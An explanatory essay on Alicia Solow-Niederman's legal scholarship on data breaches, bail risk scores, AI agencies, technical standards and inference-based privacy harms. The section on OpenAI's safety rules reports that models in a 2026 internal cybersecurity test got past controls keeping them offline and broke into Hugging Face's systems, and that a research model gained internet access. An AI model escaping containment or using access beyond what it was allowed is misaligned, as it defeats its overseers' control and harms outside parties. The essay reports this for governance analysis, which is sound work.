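# Alicia Solow-Niederman on administrative law and the governance of AI

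## Early work on data breaches, courts and risk scores, 2018 to 2019

Alicia Solow-Niederman is an American legal scholar who writes about information privacy and the regulation of new technologies, especially artificial intelligence. She worked for three years at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, before earning her law degree at Harvard in 2017. She then held a fellowship in AI, law and policy at UCLA School of Law, clerked for a federal trial judge in Washington for a year, and taught for two years at Harvard and one at the University of Iowa. She joined George Washington University in August 2023 and sits on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. Her CV lists an August 2023 consultation with OpenAI on regulating frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. According to her Berkman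 Klein Center profile, the common thread in her work is regulation that takes account of social, economic and political power.

Much of this work concerns who should make rules, and in the US legislatures, government agencies and courts all do. Legislatures pass statutes. Agencies fill in the details of those statutes and enforce them, and administrative law governs how they do so and how they answer to courts and the public. Judges build up the common law case by case, including the law of torts, which are civil wrongs that a victim can sue over. No single federal statute covers personal data. Separate laws cover health records, credit reports, bank data and school files. For much other data, the US relies on notice and choice, in which a company discloses its data practices and the individual accepts or declines.

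Machine learning, the dominant method in AI, means building a model by finding statistical patterns in data instead of writing its rules by hand. In an interview for the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *Holding Algorithms Accountable* (2020), Solow-Niederman gave the example of a program that sorts photos of cats and dogs. Developers feed it thousands of pictures, it finds patterns such as the cats' pointier ears and smaller snouts, and the developers adjust the model until it sorts new photos well enough. People make choices throughout, such as which animals to include, which data to use and which statistical function to fit. She objected to headlines about AI "learning" or "tricking its creators" because they hide those choices.

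### Data breaches and the duty of confidence

In September 2017 the credit-monitoring company Equifax disclosed a breach involving the Social Security numbers, birth dates and other details of more than 140 million Americans. A month later the press reported that a 2013 breach had affected three billion Yahoo email accounts. In *Beyond the Privacy Torts*, Solow-Niederman (2018) wrote that Congress had for years responded to major breaches by introducing bills that it did not pass. She expected the same after Equifax and proposed that state courts provide a remedy instead.

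The choice of state courts was partly tactical. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury, and a person whose data has leaked but who has not yet lost money may struggle to show one. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron attribute this difficulty to the harm being intangible and mostly a risk of future injury. They add that the Supreme Court made the problem worse when it held in 2013 that fear and anxiety about surveillance were too speculative to count, then accepted in 2016 that a risk of injury could sometimes be enough.

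Solow-Niederman found that the four privacy torts, the obvious claims to bring after a data breach, were a bad fit. These torts are intrusion on someone's seclusion, public disclosure of embarrassing private facts, false light (publicity that gives a misleading impression of someone) and appropriation of a person's name or likeness. All but appropriation centre on exposure, with a newspaper that publishes a private fact as the model defendant, whereas a data breach may involve no publication. On her account, the customer is already injured when a single thief copies a file, because the company has failed to keep safe what the customer handed over. She also thought the First Amendment increasingly likely to shield defendants, because a tort that penalises spreading information penalises speech.

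She turned instead to breach of confidence. The idea goes back at least to 1849, when an English court stopped a printer from displaying etchings that Prince Albert had entrusted to him. American state courts already apply versions of it, mostly to medical providers. To extend it, she drew on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of an "information fiduciary", a company that holds people's data in a relationship of trust and so owes them special duties. She proposed treating businesses that hold consumer data from commercial transactions as a limited kind of fiduciary, which she named "data confidants", with a duty to keep that data secure.

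A plaintiff would have to establish several things:

- **Duty.** The test is whether a reasonable person would have shared the information believing it would not be secure. If the answer is no, the company owed a duty of confidence. The duty also reaches third parties along the chain of commerce, which is how Equifax comes in: many of the people affected had never knowingly dealt with it.
- **Breach.** The company must have fallen below an established security standard, such as the Federal Trade Commission's Fair Information Practice Principles or the international ISO 27000 series. Equifax had failed to install a software patch; Yahoo had kept using an encryption method with known flaws.
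- **A link to the loss.** A customer whose password was stolen could not win by showing that the company left birth dates unencrypted while storing all its passwords safely.

Courts would deal with damages separately, and could compensate for anxiety as well as financial loss.

Solow-Niederman calls this strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, and defends it with the economic theory of accidents associated with Guido Calabresi. Under that theory, the cost of an accident should fall on whoever is better placed to weigh it against the cost of prevention. A consumer cannot inspect Equifax's servers, and changing a password does little once a Social Security number has been stolen. She argues that the hacker's crime should not excuse the company from liability if its own choices made the crime possible or more likely.

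Requiring proof of a missed standard makes the tort look much like negligence, as she anticipated. She replied that in the law on defective products, strict liability still signals the breach of some duty, and only "absolute" liability does not. The practical difference is smaller than the label suggests. A negligence defendant can argue that it took reasonable care overall, but under her tort a company would be liable if a missed standard let the thief in. A company that met every known standard would owe nothing, so some victims would still go without redress. She left open which standards count and who may set them.

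The duty could also erode, because it depends on a reasonable expectation of security, and that expectation becomes less reasonable as breaches grow more common. Solow-Niederman answered that courts should not use consumers' resignation as the benchmark, because it reflects their lack of power and information. She conceded that legislation might be needed if the expectation did collapse. Citron had earlier concluded that breach of confidence would probably not cover data brokers, which have no relationship with the people in their files. Solow-Niederman therefore has to rely heavily on an implied relationship to cover Equifax, the case that prompted her essay.

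Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took another route. It held that entities collecting personal data owe the people concerned a duty of reasonable care to protect them, which is ordinary negligence, and left open what counts as harm (*Information Fiduciaries and the Duty to Care for Data*, 2021). The ruling supports, to some extent, Solow-Niederman's view that common law courts can act where Congress does not, but it does not support strict liability. In *Breached!* (2022), Solove and Hartzog argue that data security law fails because it concentrates too much on the breach itself. Lawsuits brought after a breach are open to that criticism, even if the threat of liability leads some companies to patch their software sooner.

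### The "law of the horse"

The data breach essay extends an old body of law to a new problem. Lawyers had long debated whether technology needs its own law. In 1996 the federal judge Frank Easterbrook warned that a separate law of cyberspace would be like a "law of the horse". One could collect every case about selling horses or being kicked by them, he argued, but would learn more from studying contract and tort. Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that cyberlaw could teach something general about the limits of law as a regulator of behaviour and how law might get past them.

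In 2019, Solow-Niederman introduced a set of papers from her UCLA seminar with *Emerging Digital Technology and the "Law of the Horse"*. In it, she called the question of whether tech law is a distinct field a possible "red herring". Because code now touches almost every area of law, she found it more useful to ask what to do when a particular technology unsettles a particular rule. Lawmakers can leave the rule alone, update a concept inside it, or replace it.

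One of the papers, by Phillip Shaverdian, shows the difference. Copyright's "first sale" doctrine lets the buyer of a copy resell it. Courts have tended to ask whether the copy is tangible, but what matters is whether it is rivalrous, meaning that only one person can have it at a time. A physical book is both, but a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, can in principle create a digital item that is rivalrous without being tangible. A court could respond by separating the two concepts, or lawmakers could rewrite the doctrine.

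This is a sensible way to sort problems, but it includes no test for choosing among the three responses. Solow-Niederman says the choice depends on values and on the people a rule will affect, so Easterbrook's side can still answer that the rule should nearly always stay as it is.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes that case at length in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He sees a recurring pattern of wonder, then fear, then legislation, from the printing press to ChatGPT. He distrusts the legislation partly because lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed rules require. Large companies are also better organised than the public, so companies like Google and Facebook end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. And agencies now face so many procedural hurdles that they struggle to update outdated rules. He argues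 that general law on torts, contracts, crime and due process avoids these problems because it was never tied to one technology. Dickinson does not rule out legal change, but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

Like Solow-Niederman in 2018, Dickinson looks to judges working case by case, but for different reasons. She turned to the courts because Congress was deadlocked, and she wanted them to recognise a new duty; her later articles are much more doubtful about courts as regulators of AI. Dickinson wants restraint for its own sake. Data breaches are a difficult case for his view. "Harm is still harm", he writes, yet American courts have disagreed for years over whether a stolen Social Security number is a harm at all. General law may well be able to handle the problem, but someone has to apply it to data breaches, and millions of people bear the losses in the meantime.

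An older objection is that the generalist picture leaves out almost the whole modern regulatory state. *The Horse Manifesto* (2015), a post on an environmental law blog, lists energy, health care, food and drug safety, finance and telecommunications. Lawyers in those fields have to master complicated policy detail, and general principles alone are of limited use to them. Dickinson would reply that agencies are a large part of the trouble. Neither position directly addresses what happened in California, where the legislature adopted a technology and ordered courts to use it.

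### Risk scores in California's courts

In most US states a person awaiting trial can go home by posting cash bail, which the court keeps if the defendant fails to return. People who cannot pay stay in jail. California's Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which the governor signed in 2018, would have replaced cash bail with a risk assessment algorithm. Such a tool compares a defendant with people arrested in the past and scores the chance of a missed court date or a new offence. Other states already used these scores. Kentucky has required judges to consider one before setting bail since 2011, according to a spring 2021 American Bar Association article, which singles out California for putting the algorithm at the centre of its reform. The bill also prompted the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, to publish its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S.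 Criminal Justice System*.

Most researchers studying risk assessment tools asked whether a given algorithm was accurate, transparent or racially biased. In *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (2019), Solow-Niederman and the UCLA computer scientists YooJung Choi and Guy Van den Broeck agreed that these questions were essential but argued that they were not enough. They treated the risk assessment statute as part of the design because it determines who may choose the tool, who may adjust it and whose idea of fairness the tool must satisfy.

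SB 10 spread those powers over several levels. The legislature required the tools to be accurate and reliable and to minimise bias. The Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts, would keep a list of approved tools and write rules on their use, including how to check them against local populations. Each county's court would pick a tool from the list and have some say over how to treat people in the middle risk band. Individual judges would still decide many cases.

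Solow-Niederman and colleagues describe the resulting tension as one between global and local authority. A single statewide definition of fairness is meant to give a defendant in Fresno the same treatment as one in San Francisco, and it keeps counties from quietly altering the tool. But counties differ in their populations, their policing and the services they can offer people on release, so a tool that suits the state as a whole may suit few of its counties. Local tailoring also has drawbacks, since a small county may have too few cases to check a tool properly. The article examines this tension in three technical problems: proxies, thresholds and Simpson's paradox.

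A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something that is not. No dataset records who will commit a crime, so developers use rearrest. In her UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy interview, Solow-Niederman listed problems with that choice. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, which raises the arrest rate there regardless of how people behave. Someone has to decide whether to count arrests that led to no charge, and what to do with old arrests for conduct that is no longer a crime. Inputs can also act as proxies, since a tool that isn't given a defendant's race may still use a postcode that largely reveals it. How well any proxy works can vary by county, and a developer working to a statewide specification may have no authority to address the differences. Her concern about what the data already contains continues in her later argument for governing data as well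 as algorithms.

Thresholds turn a score into a decision. A model might estimate a person's chance of rearrest at 34%, but statistics can't determine whether that is "medium" or "high". SB 10 used the categories minimal, moderate and significant risk without attaching numbers to them. Whoever sets those numbers decides how many people go to jail, which is a policy judgment even when a technician makes it.

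An invented example shows how one uniform rule can land differently in two places. Suppose that low, medium and high scores mean a rearrest rate of 10%, 30% and 60% in every county, and that courts detain everyone with a high score and release everyone else. Two counties each have 1,000 defendants:

| Invented example | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Low score (10% rearrest rate) | 700 people | 300 people |
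| Medium score (30%) | 200 people | 300 people |
| High score (60%), all detained | 100 people | 400 people |
| People who would not be rearrested | 810 | 640 |
| Of those, people the court detains | 40 (4.9%) | 160 (25%) |

The rule treats the two counties equally by one measure, because a high score means the same thing in both: 40% of the people detained would not have been rearrested. But a person who would not be rearrested is about five times as likely to be jailed in County B. County A could bring the two rates close together by also detaining its medium-risk defendants, which would raise its rate to 180 of 810, or 22%. It would then be jailing people whom County B releases with the same score. Solow-Niederman made the general point in the interview: populations differ between counties, so error rates differ between groups of people, and a policy that looks uniform at the state level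 can harm some groups much more than others. She noted that statisticians have more than 21 ways to measure fairness. Choosing among them is a political decision, which legislators have not made if their statute only requires a tool that minimises bias.

Simpson's paradox is the name for a pattern that holds inside every subgroup and reverses when the subgroups are pooled. The same invented counties can produce it. Divide the people who would not be rearrested into two groups, X and Y, with most of X living in County A and most of Y in County B:

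| Detained, among people who would not be rearrested (invented) | County A | County B | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 33 of 648 (5.1%) | 33 of 128 (25.8%) | 66 of 776 (8.5%) |
| Group Y | 7 of 162 (4.3%) | 127 of 512 (24.8%) | 134 of 674 (19.9%) |

In each county, group Y does slightly better than group X, but when the two counties are combined, Y's rate is more than twice X's. A state auditor using the combined figures would find serious bias against Y, while a county auditor would find none, or a slight bias against X. Both calculations would be correct. The statute determines which auditor can order a change, so the article argues that legislators should pay more attention to how they divide authority between state and county.

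California's bail law never took effect. Opponents forced a referendum, which suspended it, and voters rejected it as Proposition 25 in November 2020. The result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of algorithms, since the bail industry fought the measure to save its business, while some civil rights groups opposed it because they distrusted the risk scores. Cash bail remained, and many counties kept using risk tools alongside it.

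Later research on judges supports the article's broader claim that the institution matters as much as the tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US courts, found that they invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings, often to justify a punitive decision while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, and concludes that such tools take up a lot of resources and have shown no positive effect in practice. If judges use a score only when it suits them, a carefully drafted definition of fairness may never affect the defendant's case. This is a problem for the 2019 article, because better statutory design only helps where courts follow the score. The findings also strengthen the case for not buying these tools at all, a question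 Solow-Niederman deliberately set aside in her interview.

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, her other 2019 article, written with Richard Re, considers what happens if judges do come to rely on machines. It contrasts "equitable justice", in which a judge exercises moral discretion over the particular case, with "codified justice", which applies standard rules the same way to everyone. Courts have always mixed the two. AI favours the codified kind because it is cheap, fast and at least apparently impartial. Re and Solow-Niederman expect this preference to reinforce itself: as people get used to standardised decisions, they come to value consistency more and mercy less, which strengthens the case for further automation. They expect the effect to be strongest in criminal justice and in appeals, where discretion has mattered most. They also warn that the legal system could become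 harder to understand, rely too heavily on what the data records, and leave both the public and legal professionals feeling shut out. The judges who disregard their risk scores suggest that any such shift will be slow. One response is to keep a human judge for the hard cases, but somebody must still decide which cases are hard. Re and Solow-Niederman put more hope in government doing more to shape the market for these tools before courts buy them.

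## The case against relying on an AI agency or on technical standards, 2020 to 2024

Several scholars thought the US needed a new federal agency for AI. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed one in *An FDA for Algorithms*, named after the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Tutt thought criminal law and tort would be "no match" for complex algorithms. His agency would sort algorithms by risk, keep dangerous ones off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe, and limit how people use them. The law professor Ryan Calo had already proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. In a passage that Tutt (2019) quotes, Calo argued that robots raise legal problems of a kind that earlier computing had not. His commission would at first have advised other bodies instead of writing its own rules.

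Solow-Niederman (2020) argued in *Administering Artificial Intelligence* that neither an AI agency nor technical standards would be of much lasting use. She thought AI was unusual because it combined three technical attributes (speed, complexity and unpredictability) with its "strategic context", her term for the institutions and incentives that steer its development. She did not think it was different in kind from drugs or pollution, which agencies already regulate.

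### What strains an agency

An agency mostly works by writing rules in advance, licensing products before sale, or investigating and punishing afterwards. Rulemaking has the most trouble keeping up with AI, because a company can change a model in an afternoon, while a US agency usually has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the final version in court, which can take years.

Complexity makes it hard to know whom to regulate. In her UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy interview, Solow-Niederman said that data scientists, programmers, hardware specialists, lawyers and business executives are among the people whose decisions shape an algorithm. A rule aimed at one group can miss a choice that another group made. Machine learning also finds correlations without identifying causes, so a developer may be able to show an inspector that a model works but not explain why.

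Unpredictable behavior is hard to regulate because a rule has to describe what it forbids. Solow-Niederman's example was Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in American children's books who follows every instruction literally. A cleaning robot told to clean up as fast as possible might knock over everything in its path. It would be doing what its makers asked, and no regulator would have thought to ban that behavior.

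Governments regulate financial markets, which are also fast, complex and unpredictable. AI's technical attributes alone therefore can't support the argument, which also depends heavily on the strategic context, in which private companies have most of the money and expertise. Mulligan (2026) similarly argues that uniform rules set in advance do not suit AI, and that the engineers who make the detailed design decisions work for private firms.

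### The drug-approval comparison

Solow-Niederman found the FDA a tempting model. It works in a highly technical field and has to weigh a new treatment's benefit against its danger to patients. Before a drug goes on sale, the manufacturer must prove with scientific evidence that it is safe and effective for a narrowly specified use.

Two features of drugs make FDA approval workable. Developing a drug takes years and a great deal of capital, so a regulator's review fits into an already slow process. The molecule also stays the same after the FDA approves it. Algorithms can be much quicker to build, at least in theory, and companies update them often. They need to, because a model trained on old data makes worse predictions as the world changes. A company that had to seek approval for every update would put off updates that its users need, but if it could update freely, the approval would soon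 apply to a product that no longer existed. Solow-Niederman called this tension "irreconcilable".

That was too strong. The FDA regulates medical software as a device, and in 2022 Congress let it approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. This works for a product with a known purpose, such as software that reads scans. It helps much less with a general-purpose model, which has no narrowly specified use to test, so the "specified use" part of her comparison has held up better than the part about updates.

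Her objection was also limited to drug-style approval "as an overarching solution for all algorithms". Tutt did not propose the same review for every algorithm. His agency would first decide which ones were dangerous enough to need it. They disagree about whether a single agency could do that sorting well across cars, hiring, medicine and everything else.

### The environmental-law comparison

Solow-Niederman considered environmental law the most promising comparison in theory. Officials who manage an ecosystem must deal with waterways, wildlife and human activity at once, and act before the science is settled. They also depend on private actors, as anyone governing AI does. Some environmental regulators have therefore tried "collaborative governance", in which they negotiate with companies instead of simply issuing orders. The approach is attractive because a company knows its own operations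 better than an outsider can.

Negotiation only protects the public if the public side can check what the company says and hold it to its promises. Solow-Niederman said that experience in environmental law had shown a great risk that nobody would hold the companies properly to account. She was wary of the same risk with AI, largely because public investment was so small. She mentioned a national AI commission that had asked for $2 billion in public funding for 2021, "a pittance" beside what companies were spending. *Scoping AI Governance* also warns that where checks on industry are weak, sharing regulation with companies can increase their power, because outsiders assume that officials had a real say and find the result harder to challenge.

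A supporter of Tutt or Calo could use this point to argue for an agency. If government lacks the expertise to bargain with AI companies, an agency that hires engineers and can demand documents is an obvious way to acquire it. Even Calo's advisory commission would have helped. Solow-Niederman could answer that a new agency would start out dependent on the companies for information and might never catch up. Her argument therefore works better against expecting an agency to solve the problem alone than against having one at all.

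### Coding choices as policy, and data as the place to intervene

In the 2019 draft of *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, Solow-Niederman wrote that seemingly technical decisions regulate how people behave, and that this "fundamental, yet under-recognized problem" would remain even if government closed the gap in resources. One example is the choice of a cut-off for "high risk" that sends defendants to jail. Another is the choice of braking settings in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As she described the accident in the interview, the software failed to recognise a woman walking with a bicycle, and the company had disabled automatic braking to give a smoother ride. That setting traded a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's comfort, and neither a legislature nor a road safety agency had the chance to decide whether to make the same trade.

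When companies make enough of these decisions, she calls the result private governance. People live under rules that firms wrote into their products, and voters have no control over those firms. An agency that reviews the finished product comes in late, after the company has made the important choices.

She therefore proposed to start earlier, with the data. Machine learning depends on data, much of which comes from the public, and a company has to gather it before it has a product to sell. Her example was Clearview AI, which copied photographs from websites to build a facial recognition tool. People who had put a picture on social media never got to consider whether they wanted it used that way. Rules about collecting and reusing data would force that discussion before the tool existed and let the public debate which values to protect without having to understand the model.

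In the interview she expressed this as a preference and did not offer a plan. She said she did not know "the right overarching governance solution", and she named no regulator or statute. The most concrete measure she mentioned was other researchers' idea of labelling datasets the way food packets list nutrients, so that developers can see what a dataset lacks. The abstract of the 2020 article is similarly cautious. It calls for governance of data "rather than only" of what algorithms produce, which leaves room for other rules.

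Her own examples from the interview give a fair idea of how far data rules could reach:

| Example | Source of the harm | Would a data rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview's facial recognition tool | Photographs copied without permission | Yes, by barring the collection or the reuse |
| Facial recognition trained only on white faces | Unrepresentative data | Yes, by setting minimum standards for a dataset |
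| Hiring tool that prefers men | Accurate records from a company that mostly employed men | Partly, since someone must still decide what the tool should predict |
| Uber's test car | Failure to recognise the pedestrian, and disabled braking | Perhaps for the recognition, but not for the braking |
| Cleaning robot that knocks things over | A badly specified goal | No |

Data rules help most with protecting privacy and people left out of a dataset, but do little about a bad goal, a reckless setting or a harmful use of a sound model. *Scoping AI Governance* also points to advances that let machine learning do more with less data, which would weaken any control that works by limiting the supply of data.

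The interview covered only narrow AI, meaning systems that carry out a single defined task. She described AI with human-level reasoning as speculative. This matters for the data governance proposal because a narrow tool's data is a good guide to what the tool will do. A tool built on rearrest records, for example, produces a rearrest score. Developers train today's general-purpose models on enormous mixed collections of text, and the same model may write software, give medical advice or search for security flaws. A rule about the training data has much less bearing on any one of those uses. Data governance suited the AI of 2020 better than it suits the AI of 2026, although it still directly addresses the continuing problem of Clearview-style copying.

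### Soft law and the politics of standards

By 2020, companies, professional bodies and governments had produced many voluntary codes and principles, known as soft law because they lack the force of law. "We're drowning in soft law," Solow-Niederman said that year. Because so many professions are involved in building a system, she asked whose code of conduct would count and who would feel bound by it. She still thought soft law was necessary, and suggested that government could bring designers together to develop a professional ethos without dictating its content. She thought soft law was most likely to work for technical standards, because an objective specification is easier to write than a rule about bias or fairness.

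Solow-Niederman was more sceptical of standards a few years later. In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2024), she argued that AI standards are neither objective nor neutral. The title recalls *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner on how the design of machines and structures can favour some people over others.

Her evidence comes from the European Union, China and the United States. The three have quite different systems for making standards, which Brookings (2024) calls "co-regulation", a "supervised dual-track" and an "industry-led approach":

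- **European Union.** The law sets broad requirements, and private standards bodies fill in the detail. If the law demands that a system be accurate or free of bias, engineers on a committee may end up deciding how accurate and by which measure of bias.
- **China.** Government standards exist alongside standards that industry associations write, and the state supervises both. Official priorities can enter openly, through the government's own standards, or through its oversight of the associations.
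- **United States.** Companies and professional bodies do most of the work, and adoption is usually voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, convenes and advises, and in January 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The firms that can afford to send experts to meetings have the most say.

Solow-Niederman argues that admitting that technical standards involve value choices undermines the reason for wanting them. A standard appeals to legislators because it looks like a single best way of doing something, worked out by experts, that any country or industry can adopt. Once it is clear that a particular committee settled a contested question under particular pressures, a government elsewhere has good reason to reopen the question. If every government does so, no common standard remains, but if none does, they have all adopted one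 committee's politics.

The argument is strong for a standard on fairness, because two reasonable measures can disagree about the same tool, as the invented counties in the earlier discussion of bail showed. It is weaker where most of the benefit comes from everyone using the same standard. The shape of a USB-C plug also reflects commercial interests, but most people are better off with one plug than with five. AI needs some standards of that kind, for instance on file formats or on how to report test results.

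### The defence of standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for relying on private standards. They concede at the start that standards are voluntary, that industry may capture the process, and that it may lack democratic legitimacy. They reply that every real institution has faults, and that it is a mistake to reject a workable arrangement because it falls short of an ideal one. The economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana" fallacy. Mueller and Yoo call standards a "second-best" option and compare them mainly with traditional regulation as it actually operates.

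Mueller and Yoo find four advantages for standards in that comparison. Different groups can develop them independently, so several can compete and the better ones spread. The people who write them know the technology. They can change more quickly than statutes, and they cross borders more easily. Mueller and Yoo also distinguish standards from the many statements of principle that Solow-Niederman complained about. A principle such as "accountability" gives an engineer almost no guidance, whereas a standard can specify a test or a procedure.

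The first of these advantages partly answers her objection, because if several standards compete, nobody has to pretend that one of them is the best formula. But competition improves standards only if someone chooses between them on the right grounds. A company buying hiring software can easily see whether it is cheap and works with the payroll system. The company has less reason to care how the software treats rejected applicants, who are not the software's customers.

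Mueller and Yoo think careful design and strategic government support can manage these problems. Solow-Niederman's 2020 concern applies here too, because a government needs its own expertise to know which standards to support and when companies have distorted the process. Neither side has measured whether products built to AI standards treat people better, so for now they disagree about which institution to trust.

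Europe offers the best test, since the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies heavily on standards. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a company that follows a "harmonised" standard under the Act is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. Following the standard is formally optional, but a company that doesn't must show that it complies without the benefit of that presumption. Bisconti and Galisai add that these standards are hard to write because AI systems can behave differently from one run to the next, their behaviour depends on their data, and methods for evaluating them are immature. Much the same features led Solow-Niederman to doubt that an agency could cope with AI.

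The politics have also become more visible. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which people had generally had to buy, because they form part of EU law. Later the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set aside their usual consensus process to produce AI standards in time for the Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* objects that other countries accept such standards only because they are made by consensus. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, observes that policymakers in the US, the EU, Britain and Australia are shifting their focus from harm to productivity and innovation. He favours standards, but this shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are neutral. The European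 experience supports Solow-Niederman on where standards come from. It has not yet shown that they fail, and Mueller and Yoo could fairly say that Europe's troubles come from tying private standards to a statute.

### OpenAI's safety rules as a test case

Solow-Niederman warned about private governance more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and applying her warning to the company's safety rules in 2026 goes beyond what she wrote in that article. Applying it to OpenAI is still a good test, because the company has published an unusual amount about how it makes decisions about these rules.

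In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. The company paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

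Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the Critical level, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisory group also settles disagreements about whether to tell the public of an incident, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), which summarised OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy. The company thus sets the danger level, judges whether its model has reached it, chooses the response and can change the rules afterwards. This is very close to what Solow-Niederman predicted. The pauses show that a company can restrain itself even when that puts it at some disadvantage, but her complaint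 was about accountability, and the public would have had little say if OpenAI had decided to carry on.

Some of the details fit her 2020 argument less well. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, as 日本時事新聞 explains. That looks a lot like drug approval, with the company in the FDA's place. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further and wrote that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback. It aspires to documents that amount to "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. If the company can build approval stages into its own work, speed is no longer a convincing reason why a public body could not do the same for the few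 largest models. Data rules would have been little use here, because the problems were in what the models did and how well OpenAI contained them.

OpenAI's governance is not wholly private either. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July incident. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, but it plans to develop voluntary standards with other leading labs "with or without government support". If those standards are ready before Congress acts, legislators may well start from thresholds the companies wrote.

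## Privacy law and the inference economy, 2021 to 2026

Solow-Niederman's 2020 proposal to govern data left open what the rules should say. US privacy law, the obvious place to look, mostly tries to give people control over information about themselves. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), Solow-Niederman argued that machine learning had pushed this approach "past its breaking point". An organisation can infer a sensitive fact, meaning predict it with some probability, from data it already holds, so it does not have to obtain the fact from anyone. She called an economy that runs on such predictions the inference economy.

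### Why individual control fails

Paul Ohm, a law professor, reviewed a September 2021 draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship. He began with a *New York Times* story from about a decade earlier, which revealed that the retailer Target could predict customers' pregnancies from changes in their shopping. Target's analysts had studied women who joined its baby registry, noticed that they bought more unscented lotion and mineral supplements, among other things, and looked for the same habits in other customers.

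Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 women shop at a store and 200 of them are pregnant. The store estimates from its registry that 40% of pregnant customers buy a particular mix of lotion and supplements, compared with 2% of other customers. If it flags everyone who buys that mix, it would flag 80 women who are pregnant and 196 who are not. A flagged woman has a 29% chance of being pregnant, compared with 2% for customers in general. The store still doesn't know whether she is. It has what Solow-Niederman calls "information that might be about you", and it can treat all 276 women the same way.

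A shopper can't easily protect herself from this, because she would have to know in advance that buying lotion is revealing. Staying off the registry would not help, because the store learned the pattern from other women. The law is little help, since it assumes that privacy is about personal, identifiable information. The link between lotion and pregnancy identifies nobody, but it lets the store draw conclusions about each new customer.

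Solow-Niederman also returned to Clearview AI, her example from 2020. Its facial recognition tool could affect people who never dealt with the company that collected the data. Suppose someone's friend posts a photograph of them on Facebook, and Clearview copies it. Later a police officer uploads a still from a security camera, and the tool returns the photograph as a likely match. The match is also an inference and may be wrong, but it gives the officer a lead, and the person may face questioning or arrest. As Ohm points out, Target at least had a relationship with its customers. The person in the photograph may never have heard of Clearview and may not even have a Facebook account.

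Suing over an inference is also difficult. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) explains that privacy law still treats information as something a person hands over, whereas a company builds an inference. An inference can affect someone's life without a clear moment of injury to show a court, and data breach victims face much the same obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* finds a similar mismatch in state privacy laws and proposed federal ones. They generally assume that harm comes from collecting or disclosing identifiable information, and that people can reasonably anticipate how companies will use it.

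### From a line to a triangle

Most privacy law deals with the relationship between an individual and the organisation that collects the data. Solow-Niederman adds a third party, the information processor, which draws the inferences. The relationship becomes a triangle, and she argues that the law neglects how much collectors and processors depend on each other.

Privacy law is most developed in the relationship between the individual and the data collector. Notice and choice governs this relationship, as do the separate federal laws on health, credit and children's data. The draft proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against platforms that say they prohibit scraping, the automated copying of web pages, but fail to detect or stop it. Platforms would then have to look out for companies like Clearview, and users would not have to know that Clearview exists.

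Contracts, terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, are the main legal controls between the collector and the processor. The draft suggested that Facebook could have used the act to stop Clearview if it had noticed the copying, invoked its terms of service and sued. Ohm called this counterintuitive, since many commentators are wary of reading the act broadly against scraping, which researchers and journalists also do. A federal appeals court weakened this suggestion in April 2022, when it held, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ, that scraping public profiles probably does not violate the act. Even with a stronger statute, the public would depend on Facebook having its own reasons to sue.

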